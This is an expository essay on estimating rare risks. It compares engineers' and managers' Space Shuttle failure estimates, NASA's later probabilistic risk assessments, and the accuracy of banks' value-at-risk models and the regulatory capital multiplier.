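In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's 1986 report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

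IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) traces the lower figure to a safety analysis that NASA's Johnson Space Center published in 1985. The analysts gave each possible failure on their worksheets a likelihood level, and a separate table converted the levels into probabilities. They rated a fracture in a booster's casing or joints, which is close to what destroyed Challenger, at a level equivalent to one in 100,000. Five weeks after the accident, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told a congressional hearing that such probabilities came from engineering judgement in a review of the design, and that one in 100,000 was "our design objective".

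NASA's managers were using an objective for the Shuttle as a description of the Shuttle they had built. Feynman noticed the same confusion in a NASA document which said that, because the Shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". He asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The estimated failure rate of one in 100,000 also hardly changed whether it described a part or the whole vehicle. Managers gave it for the main engines alone, the Johnson analysts gave it for a booster fracture, and Feynman reports it for the whole vehicle. If the boosters and the engines each destroy one flight in 100,000, the vehicle is lost on at least about one flight in 50,000.

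The engineers based their estimate partly on a count of past failures. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, looked at nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found 121 failures, about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature rockets, since new designs fail more often. He wrote that special care might bring the rate below one in 100, but probably not to one in 1,000. Each Shuttle used two boosters, so a failure rate of one in 100 per booster means about one in 50 per flight.

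Feynman made a short calculation of the risk from the main engines. They had run for about 250,000 seconds, in flight and on test stands, with perhaps 16 serious failures, 13 of them in the first half of that time. A mission ran each engine for about 500 seconds, so the total was equivalent to 500 missions by a single engine. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one surprise, or one per 500 engine-missions. A Shuttle had three engines but could survive some failures, so he took 1 in 500 as the minimum risk of a failed mission from surprises in the engines. Known but unfixed faults added to this risk.

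The engineers did not all agree. Those at NASA's Marshall center put the risk from the engines at one in 300, while those at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, put it at one in 10,000. An independent consultant put it at one or two in 100. Feynman concluded that the Shuttle's chance of failure was around 1%, and said that it was difficult to be more accurate.

### The booster record and why NASA set it aside

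NASA had seen estimates like the engineers' well before the accident. It planned to launch the Galileo probe to Jupiter from a Shuttle, and because Galileo carried plutonium, a presidential directive required a safety review. According to IEEE Spectrum, the consulting firm J. H. Wiggins found in a 1979–1982 study that earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically between once in 59 launches and once in 34. The committee overseeing the contract objected that the record included motors 10 to 20 years old. It substituted a failure rate of one in 1,000 per booster, and added a second case of one in 10,000 to allow for improvements made for carrying crews.

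In 1983 Robert Weatherwax and William Colglazier re-examined the data for the Air Force. They wrote that the Wiggins study had presented the launch record and then disregarded it, apparently at its sponsor's direction. From that record, they estimated a failure rate of about one in 100. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) plots Weatherwax's analysis at one in 35, perhaps because it shows the risk of a whole flight.

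The federal panel that reviewed nuclear launches settled on a one in 1,000 chance of a booster failure, after three risk analysts had studied 1,903 launches of solid-fuel rockets. The panel was still arguing with NASA over the figure when Challenger flew, the Los Angeles Times reported in *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*. The panel's Pentagon member told Congress that it "couldn't stretch the historical data" as far as one in 100,000.

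Silveira replied that the analysts had ignored advances in rocket design and the extra safety margins in rockets that carry people. He also recalled that NASA had tried such calculations for the Apollo moon programme in the 1960s and rejected them as too pessimistic. General Electric had put the chance of landing a man on the moon and bringing him back at less than 5%. Apollo crews then landed and returned on six of their seven attempts. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, explain that the Apollo analysts had used deliberately cautious values for the failure of each subsystem when they should have used averages, and that the caution accumulated in the total. NASA's managers therefore had good reason to distrust that study, but the booster estimates did not have this problem because they came from counting launches.

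The argument about better design had some merit too. Over the whole programme, the Shuttle's boosters failed once in 270 uses, far less often than one in 25. The chance of exactly one failure in 270 uses is 18% if each booster fails once in 100 uses and 21% if it fails once in 1,000, so the full record does not distinguish Weatherwax and Colglazier's figure from the panel's. But most of those boosters flew with a joint that NASA redesigned after Challenger. One failure in the 50 uses up to the accident is about six times as likely at a rate of one in 100 as at one in 1,000. The panel could defend dividing the historical rate by ten to allow for progress. NASA's managers divided it by about a thousand, and at one in 100,000 the chance of a single failure in 270 uses is only 0.3%.

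NASA also had warnings from its own flights, in which hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. The designers had not expected any erosion. Before Challenger's last launch, officials noted that the erosion on an earlier flight had reached a third of the ring's radius, and that in a test the ring failed only when cut a full radius deep. They called this a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked.

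Officials also had a formula, fitted to data on a similar material, in which the depth of erosion rose as the 0.58 power of the heat. Some measurements were twice the fitted value and others were half of it, so a ring could easily erode twice as much as predicted. Lewis's group had warned that people can learn from a near miss in a reactor only if they know which parts of it were luck. Nobody knew why the erosion varied from joint to joint, which was a reason to doubt the estimate of one in 100,000.

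### What two losses can settle

If every flight carries the same risk *p*, the probability of two losses and 133 safe flights is proportional to *p*²(1 − *p*)¹³³. The likelihood ratio between the engineers' figure and the managers' is therefore

(0.01/0.00001)² × (0.99/0.99999)¹³³ ≈ 1,000,000 × 0.26 = 260,000.

Someone who began with odds of a thousand to one in favour of the managers' figure would end at 260 to one in favour of the engineers'. Testing a different official figure makes little difference. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, Bryan O'Connor, a later director of Shuttle operations, put NASA's pre-Challenger estimate at one in 10,000. The flight record is about 2,700 times more probable if the risk was one in 100 than if it was one in 10,000.

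Almost all of this evidence comes from the two losses. The 24 safe flights before Challenger, which officials had cited as a sign of safety, favoured the managers' estimate by only about 1.3 to one, because a run like that had a 79% chance of happening even at the engineers' one in 100. With the loss on the next flight, the record favoured the engineers' estimate by nearly 800 to one.

The same record provides very little evidence about smaller differences in risk. Two losses in 135 flights are only 1.06 times as probable at a constant risk of one in 60 as at one in 90. The 90% confidence interval for the risk runs from about one in 380 to one in 22. If the true risk were one in 60, the evidence would on average favour it over one in 90 by 20 to one only after about 2,500 flights, which would take more than five centuries at the Shuttle's average launch rate.

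### The official estimate after Challenger

After the accident, NASA gradually adopted the event trees and fault trees that Rasmussen's team had used for reactors. The resulting estimates did not move steadily in one direction.

| Year | Estimated risk of losing the vehicle | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1 in 78 | Launch to release of the payload |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | All phases, with many strikes by space debris left out |
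| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Limited |
| 2006 | 1 in 67 | All phases, including debris |
| 2009 | 1 in 85 | Adds docking, aborted launches, repair in orbit and crew rescue |

The 1988 study was again for Galileo, which had still not flown, and its estimate was uncertain by a factor of two. It brought the official figure roughly in line with the engineers' estimates from before the accident. The 1995 assessment was the first to attempt to estimate the risk of a whole mission. Paté-Cornell and Dillon give its range as one in 76 to one in 230, and say the analysts lacked the resources to include every component, so they left out those they assumed would add little to the risk. The analysts also left out micrometeoroid strikes on anything except the heat-shield tiles.

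After 74 flights, FlightGlobal reported that NASA expected new main engines to reduce its internal estimate of the risk of losing a Shuttle from one in 120 flights to one in 160. That improvement would save an average of one Shuttle every 480 flights. The programme made only 135, so the improvement could be estimated only with a model.

The fall to one in 234 in 1998 is harder to attribute to a safer vehicle, because that assessment was limited in scope. That year NASA also began developing software so that its own staff could update the estimates. Paté-Cornell and Dillon criticized the first version for treating accident sequences as independent even when they shared a cause, and for not dealing properly with external events. Such omissions usually lower the estimate even though the risk is unchanged.

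After Columbia, the estimated risk rose about three and a half times, to one loss in 67 flights. In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues attribute one loss in 250 flights to foam and other debris striking the heat shield during launch, and one in 320 to micrometeoroids and orbital debris. Together these make up almost half the risk. Without them, the 2006 estimate would have been about one in 128, close to the 1995 estimate of one in 131. The match may be partly luck, since the two models differed in other ways, but it suggests that most of the increase came from hazards that earlier analysts had left out or thought small, and relatively little from analysts becoming more cautious in general.

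The drop to one in 85 came mainly from the changes NASA made after Columbia. Less foam came off the tank, and crews could now inspect and repair the heat shield in orbit or wait for a rescue flight. Hamlin and colleagues calculated that these measures cut the risk from launch debris by 70%, to one in 840. They also reported that, without repair and rescue, new analysis of how little damage the edge of the wing could stand would have roughly doubled the estimated risk from orbital debris.

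They said that one in 85 agreed well with the record, which was then two losses in 129 flights. This is a weak test because both accidents happened before the improvements included in the model, and two losses would be consistent with a very wide range of estimates.

### The first flights in hindsight

Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used the late model to recalculate the risk of earlier flights, restoring the designs and hazards of each period. Benjamin and colleagues give the resulting estimate for the first flight as a one in 12 chance of disaster. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, cites slightly different figures reported by the newspaper *Florida Today*: one in nine for each of the first nine flights, one in ten for each of the next 16, and one in 90 by the end.

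Hamlin found that the risk fell in steps, and that it barely improved over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40%, and the changes after Columbia by about 35%. It rose once, by about 80%, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam and more debris began to hit the Shuttle.

On these figures, the engineers had underestimated the risk of the early flights by about a factor of ten. The flight record does little to show whether this is right. At the newspaper's figures, the first 25 flights should have produced 2.6 losses on average. Even if all 110 later flights had carried only the final risk of one in 90, the expected total would have been 3.8 losses, with about a one in four chance of two or fewer. NASA may have been lucky. But the actual sequence of flights is almost as probable under these risks as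 under a constant risk of one in 100, with a ratio of only 1.1 to one in favour of the constant risk. The case for very dangerous early flights therefore rests on what engineers learned about joints and foam, rather than on the number of losses.

Benjamin and colleagues used the reconstruction to estimate the risk that a detailed assessment would have given just before Challenger's last flight. They concluded that the real risk was about five times as high. If the real risk was one in ten, the analysts would have arrived at about one in 50, which is close to what Ullian's count of rockets already implied. The comparison also favours these hypothetical analysts, because it assumes they knew everything NASA learned in 30 years except the lessons of the two accidents.

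In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding compare NASA's assessments of the 1990s with the same reconstruction and find them many times too optimistic. They blame much of the gap on leaving out human causes, such as poor testing and missed errors, which they consider the root of most launch failures.

John Shannon, the Shuttle programme's manager in 2011, said of the real risk that "there was no way to know at the time". He may be right that nobody could have known it was one in ten, but Weatherwax and Colglazier had given the Air Force an estimate of about one in 100 three years before the Challenger accident.

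### What the models added to a rough count

Ullian's count showed that the boosters were dangerous, but not which of several thousand parts NASA should work on. NASA's own method listed every item whose failure could destroy the vehicle or end the mission, and after Challenger a review enlarged the list from 2,369 items to 4,686. The method sorted items by how bad a failure would be, but did not estimate how likely it was. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, the first trial assessments showed that a few items carried most of the risk, and that items outside the most critical category could contribute as much as 30%. The assessments also exposed trade-offs. For example, a spare auxiliary power unit protects the crew if another one stops, but adds another place where hydrazine, a flammable fuel, can leak. By 2009, ten scenarios accounted for about 74% of the total risk in the model. The presentation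 *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process* describes managers consulting the model on upgrades, launch readiness and the choice of a mission to the Hubble telescope.

A study of the heat shield in the early 1990s shows how useful such a ranking could be. Its analysts attributed about 10% of the Shuttle's total risk to the black tiles on its underside, and found that 15% of the tiles carried 85% of that. By concentrating on those tiles, inspectors could address more than 8% of the total risk. Two tiles had failed in flight by then, one of them after being hit by debris that probably came from the tank's foam insulation. The analysts pointed out that different NASA centers managed the tank and the tiles. The link between foam and the heat shield was in print about a decade before the Columbia accident.

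The larger assessments gave it little weight. In the mid-1990s the contractor attributed 90% of the danger during launch to the boosters and main engines. The foam that destroyed Columbia hit a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing, not one of the tiles that the earlier study had ranked. The official risk estimate fell to one in 234 at about the time when, according to Hamlin's reconstruction, the new way of applying foam was making the Shuttle much more dangerous. Although analysts had identified the cause of the Challenger accident in advance by tallying the record of earlier booster rockets, the more elaborate models of the 1990s ranked the cause of the Columbia accident too low.

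Estimates of how much a repair reduces risk depend on the same knowledge of causes. NASA redesigned the tank after Columbia, but on the next flight, in 2005, a large piece of foam came off again, though it missed the Shuttle. "Our mistake was that we thought we understood the mechanism for foam loss," the Shuttle manager Wayne Hale said, according to SpaceNews (2005). Hamlin and colleagues later credited half of the 70% reduction in launch-debris risk to shedding less foam and the other half to inspection, repair and rescue, which could still save a crew if the engineers had misunderstood the foam again.

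## Value at risk in banks

The Shuttle flew 135 times in thirty years, whereas a bank's traders work about 250 days a year. A bank that forecasts its daily losses can therefore find out within a few years how good the forecasts are. Since the early 1990s, large banks have made these forecasts using value at risk, or VaR, which is the loss that a portfolio should exceed with only a small, specified probability over a given period. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $10 million, the bank should lose more than that on one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. Risk managers call a day with a larger loss a violation.

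VaR doesn't measure the size of losses beyond its threshold. Suppose a trader sells insurance against a market crash. He earns a little on 999 days in 1,000 and loses $100 million on the other one. Because the crash comes less often than one day in 100, his 99% VaR is zero. But his 99% expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 1% of days, is about $10 million, because a tenth of those days bring a loss of $100 million. A bank that limits its traders by VaR alone gives them a reason to make bets like this one.

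VaR was only an internal tool until 1996, when the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulators, agreed that banks could use it to calculate the capital they must hold. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before anyone else bears them. Holding more of it is expensive, so a bank saves money by reporting a low VaR.

### From past prices to tomorrow's loss

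Most banks estimate VaR by historical simulation. In the standard version, a bank calculates what its current positions would have gained or lost on each of, say, the last 750 trading days (about three years). Its 99% VaR is roughly the eighth-worst of the 750 results. In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) found that three of the five large American banks they studied used this version.

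Historical simulation treats tomorrow's result as a random draw from the past three years of daily results, without assuming a bell curve or any other shape. If markets suddenly become more dangerous, its estimate rises slowly. Suppose daily results follow a bell curve and their spread doubles overnight, so that the correct VaR doubles too. After 60 trading days, a historical simulation with a 750-day window will have raised its VaR estimate by only about 17%. Over those 60 days, the bank can expect losses larger than its estimated VaR on about six days, compared with fewer than one if the estimate were correct.

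A different approach is to forecast the spread itself. The standard model for this, known as GARCH, calculates tomorrow's variance as

σ²ₜ₊₁ = ω + θu²ₜ + φσ²ₜ,

where u is today's surprise, the gap between the actual result and the expected one, σ² is the variance forecast for today, and the other three terms are constants fitted to past data. Suppose θ is 0.1, φ is 0.88, and the usual spread is $4 million a day. On a bell curve the 99% VaR is 2.33 times the spread, or about $9 million. After a surprise loss of $20 million, the forecast spread rises to $7.4 million and the VaR to about $17 million the next morning. In a historical simulation, the same loss would only move the VaR from the eighth-worst day to the one that used to be seventh-worst.

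### The dispute of 1997

Nassim Taleb, then an options trader, attacked VaR in an interview with the magazine *Derivatives Strategy*. Philippe Jorion, who had written a book on the method, defended it. Taleb replied in *Against Value-at-Risk* (1997) that they agreed on many points but drew different conclusions. Jorion wanted to supplement VaR with other methods, while Taleb wanted to suspend it as "potentially dangerous malpractice".

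Taleb mainly objected that nobody could estimate the probability of large losses well enough to publish one figure for them. He thought the error in the estimate was larger than the risk it was supposed to measure. He listed seven years between 1985 and 1995 in which markets had moved by 7 to 30 standard deviations, which should almost never happen under the models in use. He added that people learn from each crisis and change what they hold, so the next large loss will not resemble the last. He also predicted that bankers would use VaR as an alibi, telling shareholders and taxpayers that a loss had been unforeseeable when the bankers had taken a risk they didn't understand.

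Taleb argues both that VaR is usually too low and that its error band is too wide for the figure to be useful. He gave no alternative figure. Events of 7 to 30 standard deviations are very strong evidence against a bell curve with a fixed spread, which was a common assumption in calculating VaR at the time. They are weaker evidence against VaR in general, because a bank can estimate the loss it exceeds on one day in 100 without assuming a bell curve. The objection that people adapt applies to every method based on past prices.

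Taleb wanted risk managers to replace VaR with a list of crises without probabilities, such as the loss the bank would suffer if two securities fell to particular prices. Defenders of VaR had said that it would have prevented the heavy losses Orange County, California, suffered in 1994 on a bet on interest rates. Taleb answered that the county's problem was leverage, the ratio of what an investor holds to the investor's own money, and that a clerk could have spotted it with simple arithmetic. No probability is needed to work out that, at a leverage of ten to one, a 10% fall in the value of the holdings is enough to bankrupt the investor.

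Jorion, one of the defenders of value at risk, complained in *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems* (2002) that critics of risk-based capital rules had no plausible alternative. He also explained why two obvious candidates would fail. Having no capital requirement was unrealistic after so many costly bank failures. A requirement that ignored market risk, like the first Basel accord of 1988, would encourage banks to move into riskier assets that needed no extra capital.

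Eric Falkenstein, who was leading a VaR project when the dispute began, writes in *Nassim Taleb's Black Swan* that VaR is imperfect, "but the onus is on critics to describe a better alternative". He argues that telling a bank to use its judgement sounds wise after a crisis but is too vague to follow beforehand. He thinks VaR's real achievement was to combine the risks of currencies, bonds, shares and options in one figure, which helps managers to keep traders honest. He also thinks a correctly calculated VaR would have exposed the positions of Orange County and Barings, the British bank ruined by a single trader in Singapore.

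Falkenstein blames the losses of 2008 on the assumption that house prices would not fall, which almost everyone shared and which would have undermined any method. This is partly fair, but if prices rose throughout the data window, that assumption is built into historical simulation automatically, and nobody has to state or defend it. With a list of crises like Taleb's, someone at least has to decide whether to include falling house prices.

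Falkenstein also proposed a test of Taleb's claim that people underestimate extremes. If they do, options that pay out only in a crash should be too cheap, and an investor who keeps buying them should make money on average. The studies he cites, including one whose data covered the crash of 1987, found that sellers of these options had done better than buyers. This is good evidence that option traders knew that markets have fat tails. It doesn't show that banks' VaR figures were high enough, because people will pay more than the average loss for insurance, as they do when they insure a house.

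### Can a limit on borrowing replace a number?

Taleb's argument about leverage implies that one should borrow less. Following this advice doesn't require estimating any probability, which seems to answer the demand for a rival risk estimate, but it is difficult to decide how much less to borrow.

Suppose an investor has $10 million and holds $100 million of assets, which earn 1% a year more than the borrowing costs, after allowing for average losses. Halving the assets to $50 million gives up $500,000 a year but lets the investor survive a fall of up to 20% in their value, instead of 10%. If bankruptcy would cost the investor a further $10 million, halving the assets is worthwhile when the annual chance of a fall between 10% and 20% is above 5%. If bankruptcy would also cost other people $90 million, halving the assets is worthwhile for society when that chance is above 0.5%.

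This decision again depends on a probability, though only as a threshold, as with the safeguard against a rare disaster. Someone who has no idea whether the chance is above or below 5% can't say whether five to one is safer than necessary or still reckless.

A leverage ratio also counts every dollar of assets equally. An investor leveraged ten to one is in little danger holding three-month government bills but could be wiped out within a year holding shares of small companies. Giving riskier assets more weight corrects for this, but it requires estimating risk again. Options are also hard to count because they cost little but can gain or lose a great deal, so the investor needs a model to work out the equivalent holding of shares.

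The plain leverage ratio still has an advantage when banks have reasons to report low figures. *Why risk is so hard to measure* (Danielsson and Zhou, 2017) mentions a proposal by the economist Jürg Blum for a leverage limit that ignores risk, to be used where supervisors can't tell which banks are reporting honestly. A bank can choose a VaR model that produces a low figure, but it has much less room to argue about the total on its balance sheet. Such a limit works best alongside an estimate of risk, as protection for when the estimate is badly wrong. A manager can't use it to see which of two trading desks is taking more risk, which was Falkenstein's main reason for wanting VaR.

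### Too high in calm markets, too low in crises

Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, were the first to test the figures that banks actually used. They obtained the daily trading results and 99% VaRs of six large American banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. As a baseline, they fitted a GARCH model to each bank's total daily profit or loss. The banks' own models should have easily outperformed this baseline, because they tracked thousands of prices and tens of thousands of positions, while the baseline had no information about what the bank held.

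The period included August to October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. The following counts are totals for the six banks.

| Period | Days, all banks together | Violations expected at 1% | Violations of the banks' VaR | Violations of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 1998 | 385 | 4 | 14 | 20 |
| All other days | 3,255 | 33 | 2 | 23 |

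The banks' VaRs were far too high in ordinary markets and much too low in the crisis. Of the 16 violations over the whole period, 14 came in three months. About 36 were expected, so the total alone makes the VaRs look too cautious. At one bank, the three losses that exceeded the VaR did so by an average of nearly six standard deviations.

The baseline's violation rate was closer to the 1% target over the whole period, although its average VaR was less than half the banks' average. In the crisis it had even more violations than the banks, but they were smaller, and the total amount by which losses exceeded forecasts was about the same for both. Formal statistical tests could hardly distinguish the two methods, and the baseline had a slight unfair advantage, because Berkowitz and O'Brien fitted it to the first 165 days and then included those days in the evaluation. Even so, the banks' detailed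 models did not clearly outperform a formula with no information about the banks' positions, as they should have.

Berkowitz and O'Brien found several reasons why banks' VaR figures were high in calm markets. Banks count fees as trading income but leave them out of VaR, so a day's result is usually better than the model allows for. Some banks calculated a separate VaR for each type of trading and added them up, as if every desk would have its worst day at once. Regulators penalised banks for too many violations but not for too few. When the researchers subtracted each bank's average daily profit from its results, the average violation rate rose to about 1%, but the three most cautious banks stayed just as cautious and the bunching of violations in 1998 became worse.

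O'Brien and a new co-author, Pawel Szerszen, repeated the exercise with five large American banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis, which they date from June 2007. They found the same pattern on a larger scale. Before the crisis, the banks' average VaRs were roughly twice the loss that they exceeded on one day in 100, and most banks had almost no violations. During the crisis, every bank's violation rate was significantly above 1%, and the violations were clustered. Over the two periods combined, four of the five banks had violation rates statistically consistent with 1%. A regulator who looked only at that average would have approved models that overstated risk before June 2007 and understated it afterwards.

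The published version, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017), extends the data beyond the crisis and finds that the VaRs were then too high again. *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis*, by Tran and Tran, reports the same sequence at seven large international banks and finds that simple models were more accurate. Taleb was therefore right that VaR understated risk in a crisis, but most of the time the banks overstated it. A uniform multiplier cannot correct both errors, because any factor large enough for 2008 would raise the 2005 figures, which were already too high.

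### What the banks' figures did contain

A forecast can be poorly calibrated and still distinguish dangerous days from safe ones. Several researchers have tested whether VaR does this by comparing it with the size of the gains and losses that followed, but their results conflict.

In the earlier studies that O'Brien and Szerszen review, the VaRs that American banks disclosed contained some information about later swings in their income. Jorion found in 2002 that higher VaRs in the banks' quarterly reports tended to be followed by larger gains or losses the next quarter. Hirtle in 2003 and Liu, Ryan and Tan in 2004 found the same with similar data from between 1994 and 2002. Part of this correlation may only reflect size, because a bank with a bigger trading business has both a larger VaR and larger swings in its income. An investor could learn the size of that business from the bank's balance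 sheet.

In 2010, Pérignon and Smith found no evidence that a bank's VaR helped to forecast how much its results would vary the next day, using daily data from 2001 to 2004 for five major banks in Canada, Europe and the United States. In a companion study of four American banks, with quarterly data from late 2001 to early 2007, they found that VaRs were too high on average. But Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier studied the separate trading units of a single bank over the same years and found that VaR was correlated with the next day's volatility. The daily samples were small and came from calm years, when there was little variation in risk to detect.

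O'Brien and Szerszen's own results are more useful because they include a crisis and compare the banks with baselines. Before June 2007, the banks' VaRs had significant power to forecast the size of the next day's gain or loss. During the crisis, the VaRs at three banks kept this power. At the other two, VaR rose slowly as losses mounted and had no significant forecasting power.

The GARCH baseline had the better violation record in both periods, and its violations did not cluster in the crisis. Yet the banks' VaRs were better than the baselines at forecasting the size of the next day's gain or loss. O'Brien and Szerszen attribute part of the difference to the baseline, which overreacted to single large losses and then forecast more turbulence than occurred. They also suggest that banks benefit from recalculating past results with their current positions. If a bank sells half its shares on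 Monday, its VaR falls on Tuesday, but a formula fitted only to past profits cannot account for the sale.

The banks' models therefore added information about which days were riskier, although they were worse at estimating the level of risk. This is close to what Falkenstein claimed for VaR as a tool for supervising traders. It gives less support to regulators' use of VaR, which relies on the level to decide how much capital a bank needs.

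### When accepted models disagree

Banks usually publish VaR as a single figure with no error band. In *Model Risk of Risk Models*, Danielsson, James and colleagues (2014) describe a way to estimate how wide that band should be. They ran six common models on the same portfolio on the same day and divided the highest VaR forecast by the lowest. The result, which they call a risk ratio, is 1 if all the models agree and 3 if the lowest forecast is $1 million and the highest is $3 million. The six models included historical simulation, two versions of GARCH and a model designed for extreme values, and each forecast used the previous 1,000 trading days.

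For the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, the ratio averaged 1.76 between 1974 and 2012. The table gives the highest ratio on any day in six troubled periods. The last column shows the same calculation for the expected-shortfall measure that the Basel Committee proposed in 2013.

| Period | Highest ratio, 99% VaR | Highest ratio, 2013 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Recession of 1980 | 2.05 | 5.42 |
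| Crash of 1987 | 9.52 | 11.84 |
| Recession of 1990–91 | 2.06 | 9.80 |
| Crisis of 1998 | 4.73 | 4.94 |
| Recession of 2001 | 2.02 | 5.08 |
| Recession of 2007–09 | 6.74 | 9.46 |

The VaR models' estimates differed by at most a factor of about two in an ordinary recession, but by factors of five to ten in financial crises. This is partly because a model that gives more weight to recent days reacts to a crash at once, while one that weights all 1,000 days equally hardly changes. A bank has to choose one model, and in October 1987 that choice could have changed its estimated risk almost tenfold. According to the researchers' VoxEU column, both models in such a case may have passed their backtests, which compare past forecasts with what then happened.

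The claim by Danielsson and colleagues that their results hardly depend on any particular model is only roughly true. Without the version of GARCH that allows for fat tails, the highest ratio in 2007–09 falls from 6.74 to 4.44, and in 1998 from 4.73 to 2.96. Adding models can raise the ratio but never lower it, so its exact size depends on how many models researchers include. The contrast between recessions and crises remains after all of these changes.

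A low ratio shows only that the models agree. Before 2008, when they all relied on the same quiet years, their forecasts were close together and all low. The ratio is best read as a minimum width for the error band. Danielsson and colleagues could therefore put a figure on part of the missing uncertainty, which the reviewers of the reactor study could not do.

### How much data a reliable figure needs

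Even a bank that knew which method to use would still have to estimate rare losses from few examples. A 99% VaR based on 300 days of data depends on about three of those days. Danielsson and Zhou measured this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the returns of American shares from 1926 to 2014. They scaled each VaR estimate to 1 and calculated a band that should contain the true value 99 times in 100.

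With 300 days of data, the true VaR probably lies between 0.65 and 1.49 times the reported figure. For a bank that reports a VaR of $10 million, that is a range of $6.5 million to about $15 million. The range narrows to between 0.74 and 1.35 times the reported figure with 1,000 days, and to between 0.84 and 1.20 times with 5,000 days, or about 20 years. These ranges allow only for chance variation in the sample, not for the possibility that the coming year will be unlike it.

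Danielsson and Zhou also simulated returns whose true risk they knew. When the tails were very fat, estimates from 300 days of data ranged from 0.61 to 2.46 times the true value. The range shrank to between 0.91 and 1.11 only with 50 years of data, and they conclude that the estimates need that much daily data to behave as statistical theory predicts. Hardly any bank could use so much, because many financial instruments haven't existed for 50 years and prices from the 1970s come from a very different market.

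Analysts can partly make up for the scarcity of data by estimating losses that occur on one day in ten and scaling the result up. These losses are much more common than those on one day in 100, so they are easier to estimate accurately. Danielsson and Zhou took the average loss on the worst 10% of days and multiplied it by 1.5. In the simulation with 300 days and very fat tails, this narrowed the range from 0.61–2.46 to 0.63–1.65, but the estimates were about 7% too low on average. The factor of 1.5 has to come from other evidence about the shape of the tail, so the method replaces some of the scarce data with an assumption.

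### The regulators' multiplier

Under the 1996 rules, a bank calculates VaR over ten trading days, and may do so by multiplying the one-day figure by √10, or about 3.2. According to Jorion, the capital charge is the higher of the previous day's VaR and at least three times the average VaR over the last 60 days. In normal times, the multiplied average is higher. A bank with a steady one-day VaR of $10 million therefore has to hold at least $95 million.

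The factor of 3 makes most sense as a safety margin. It did not come from a count of past losses, though a similar factor can be derived mathematically. Chebyshev's inequality implies that, for any symmetric distribution with a known standard deviation, the loss exceeded on one day in 100 is at most 7.07 standard deviations from the centre, about three times the 2.33 for a bell curve. The factor would therefore protect a bank that knew the spread of its results but was completely wrong about their shape. It gives no such guarantee if the spread doubles in a crisis, or if the portfolio loses more in bad times than it gains in good ones.

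The margin added by the multiplier was not obviously excessive, so it is hard to dismiss as pure worry. At one of the six banks Berkowitz and O'Brien studied, a single day's loss in the autumn of 1998 was about ten times the bank's average VaR for those three months, slightly more than the minimum capital charge of 9.5 times average VaR. That loss alone did not put the bank in danger of failing because, as Jorion notes, banks then held far more capital than the rules required.

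Regulators use new evidence when they raise the factor for a bank with too many violations. They count the violations over the last 250 trading days. The factor stays at 3 for up to four violations, then increases in steps from five upward, reaching 4 at ten or more. Ten violations in 250 days is a rate of 4%, so the bank has apparently been reporting its 96% VaR instead of its 99% VaR. On a bell curve the 99% VaR is 1.33 times as large, and raising the factor from 3 to 4 corrects for the difference.

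The evidence is thin, however. By Danielsson and Zhou's figures, a bank with a perfect model has an 11% chance of five or more violations in a year. A bank whose true rate is 2%, twice what it should be, still has a 44% chance of four or fewer if the violations are independent. Distinguishing the two rates reliably would take about 765 trading days, or three years, by the same calculation as for annual disasters with risks of 1% and 2%, with days in place of years. And the violations of 1998 and 2008 were far from independent. A bank can pass for years and then have ten violations in a few months, when it already needs the capital.

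Danielsson and Zhou found that banks can also exploit the test. Its outcome depends so much on luck that a bank with typical fat-tailed returns could report a VaR at least 5% too low and still have the chance of passing that an accurate model should have. A bank whose portfolio has fatter tails can understate its VaR by more, so the rule, which was meant to discourage risk, rewards banks for taking the kind that is hardest to detect.

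### Accuracy against stability

A capital rule can change the risk it measures, which doesn't happen with meteorites or O-rings. After the crisis of 1998, some critics argued that rising VaRs had forced banks to sell, which had pushed prices down further and raised VaRs again. Danielsson and colleagues make the more general point that traders cause much of the danger in a market by reacting to each other, while the usual models treat crises as if they came from outside the market, like asteroids.

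Jorion replied that the capital charge moved too slowly to have caused panic selling in 1998. If a bank's VaR doubles overnight, the 60-day average rises by less than 2% the next day. He also argued that the banks could hardly have held the same positions, because Berkowitz and O'Brien found an average correlation of only 0.12 between the banks' daily results. But the correlations roughly doubled when Berkowitz and O'Brien compared results over five days instead of one, which weakens this second argument. The argument about speed fits well with O'Brien and Szerszen's later finding that the banks' VaRs rose together after 2007 mainly because all of them were adjusting slowly to the same crisis.

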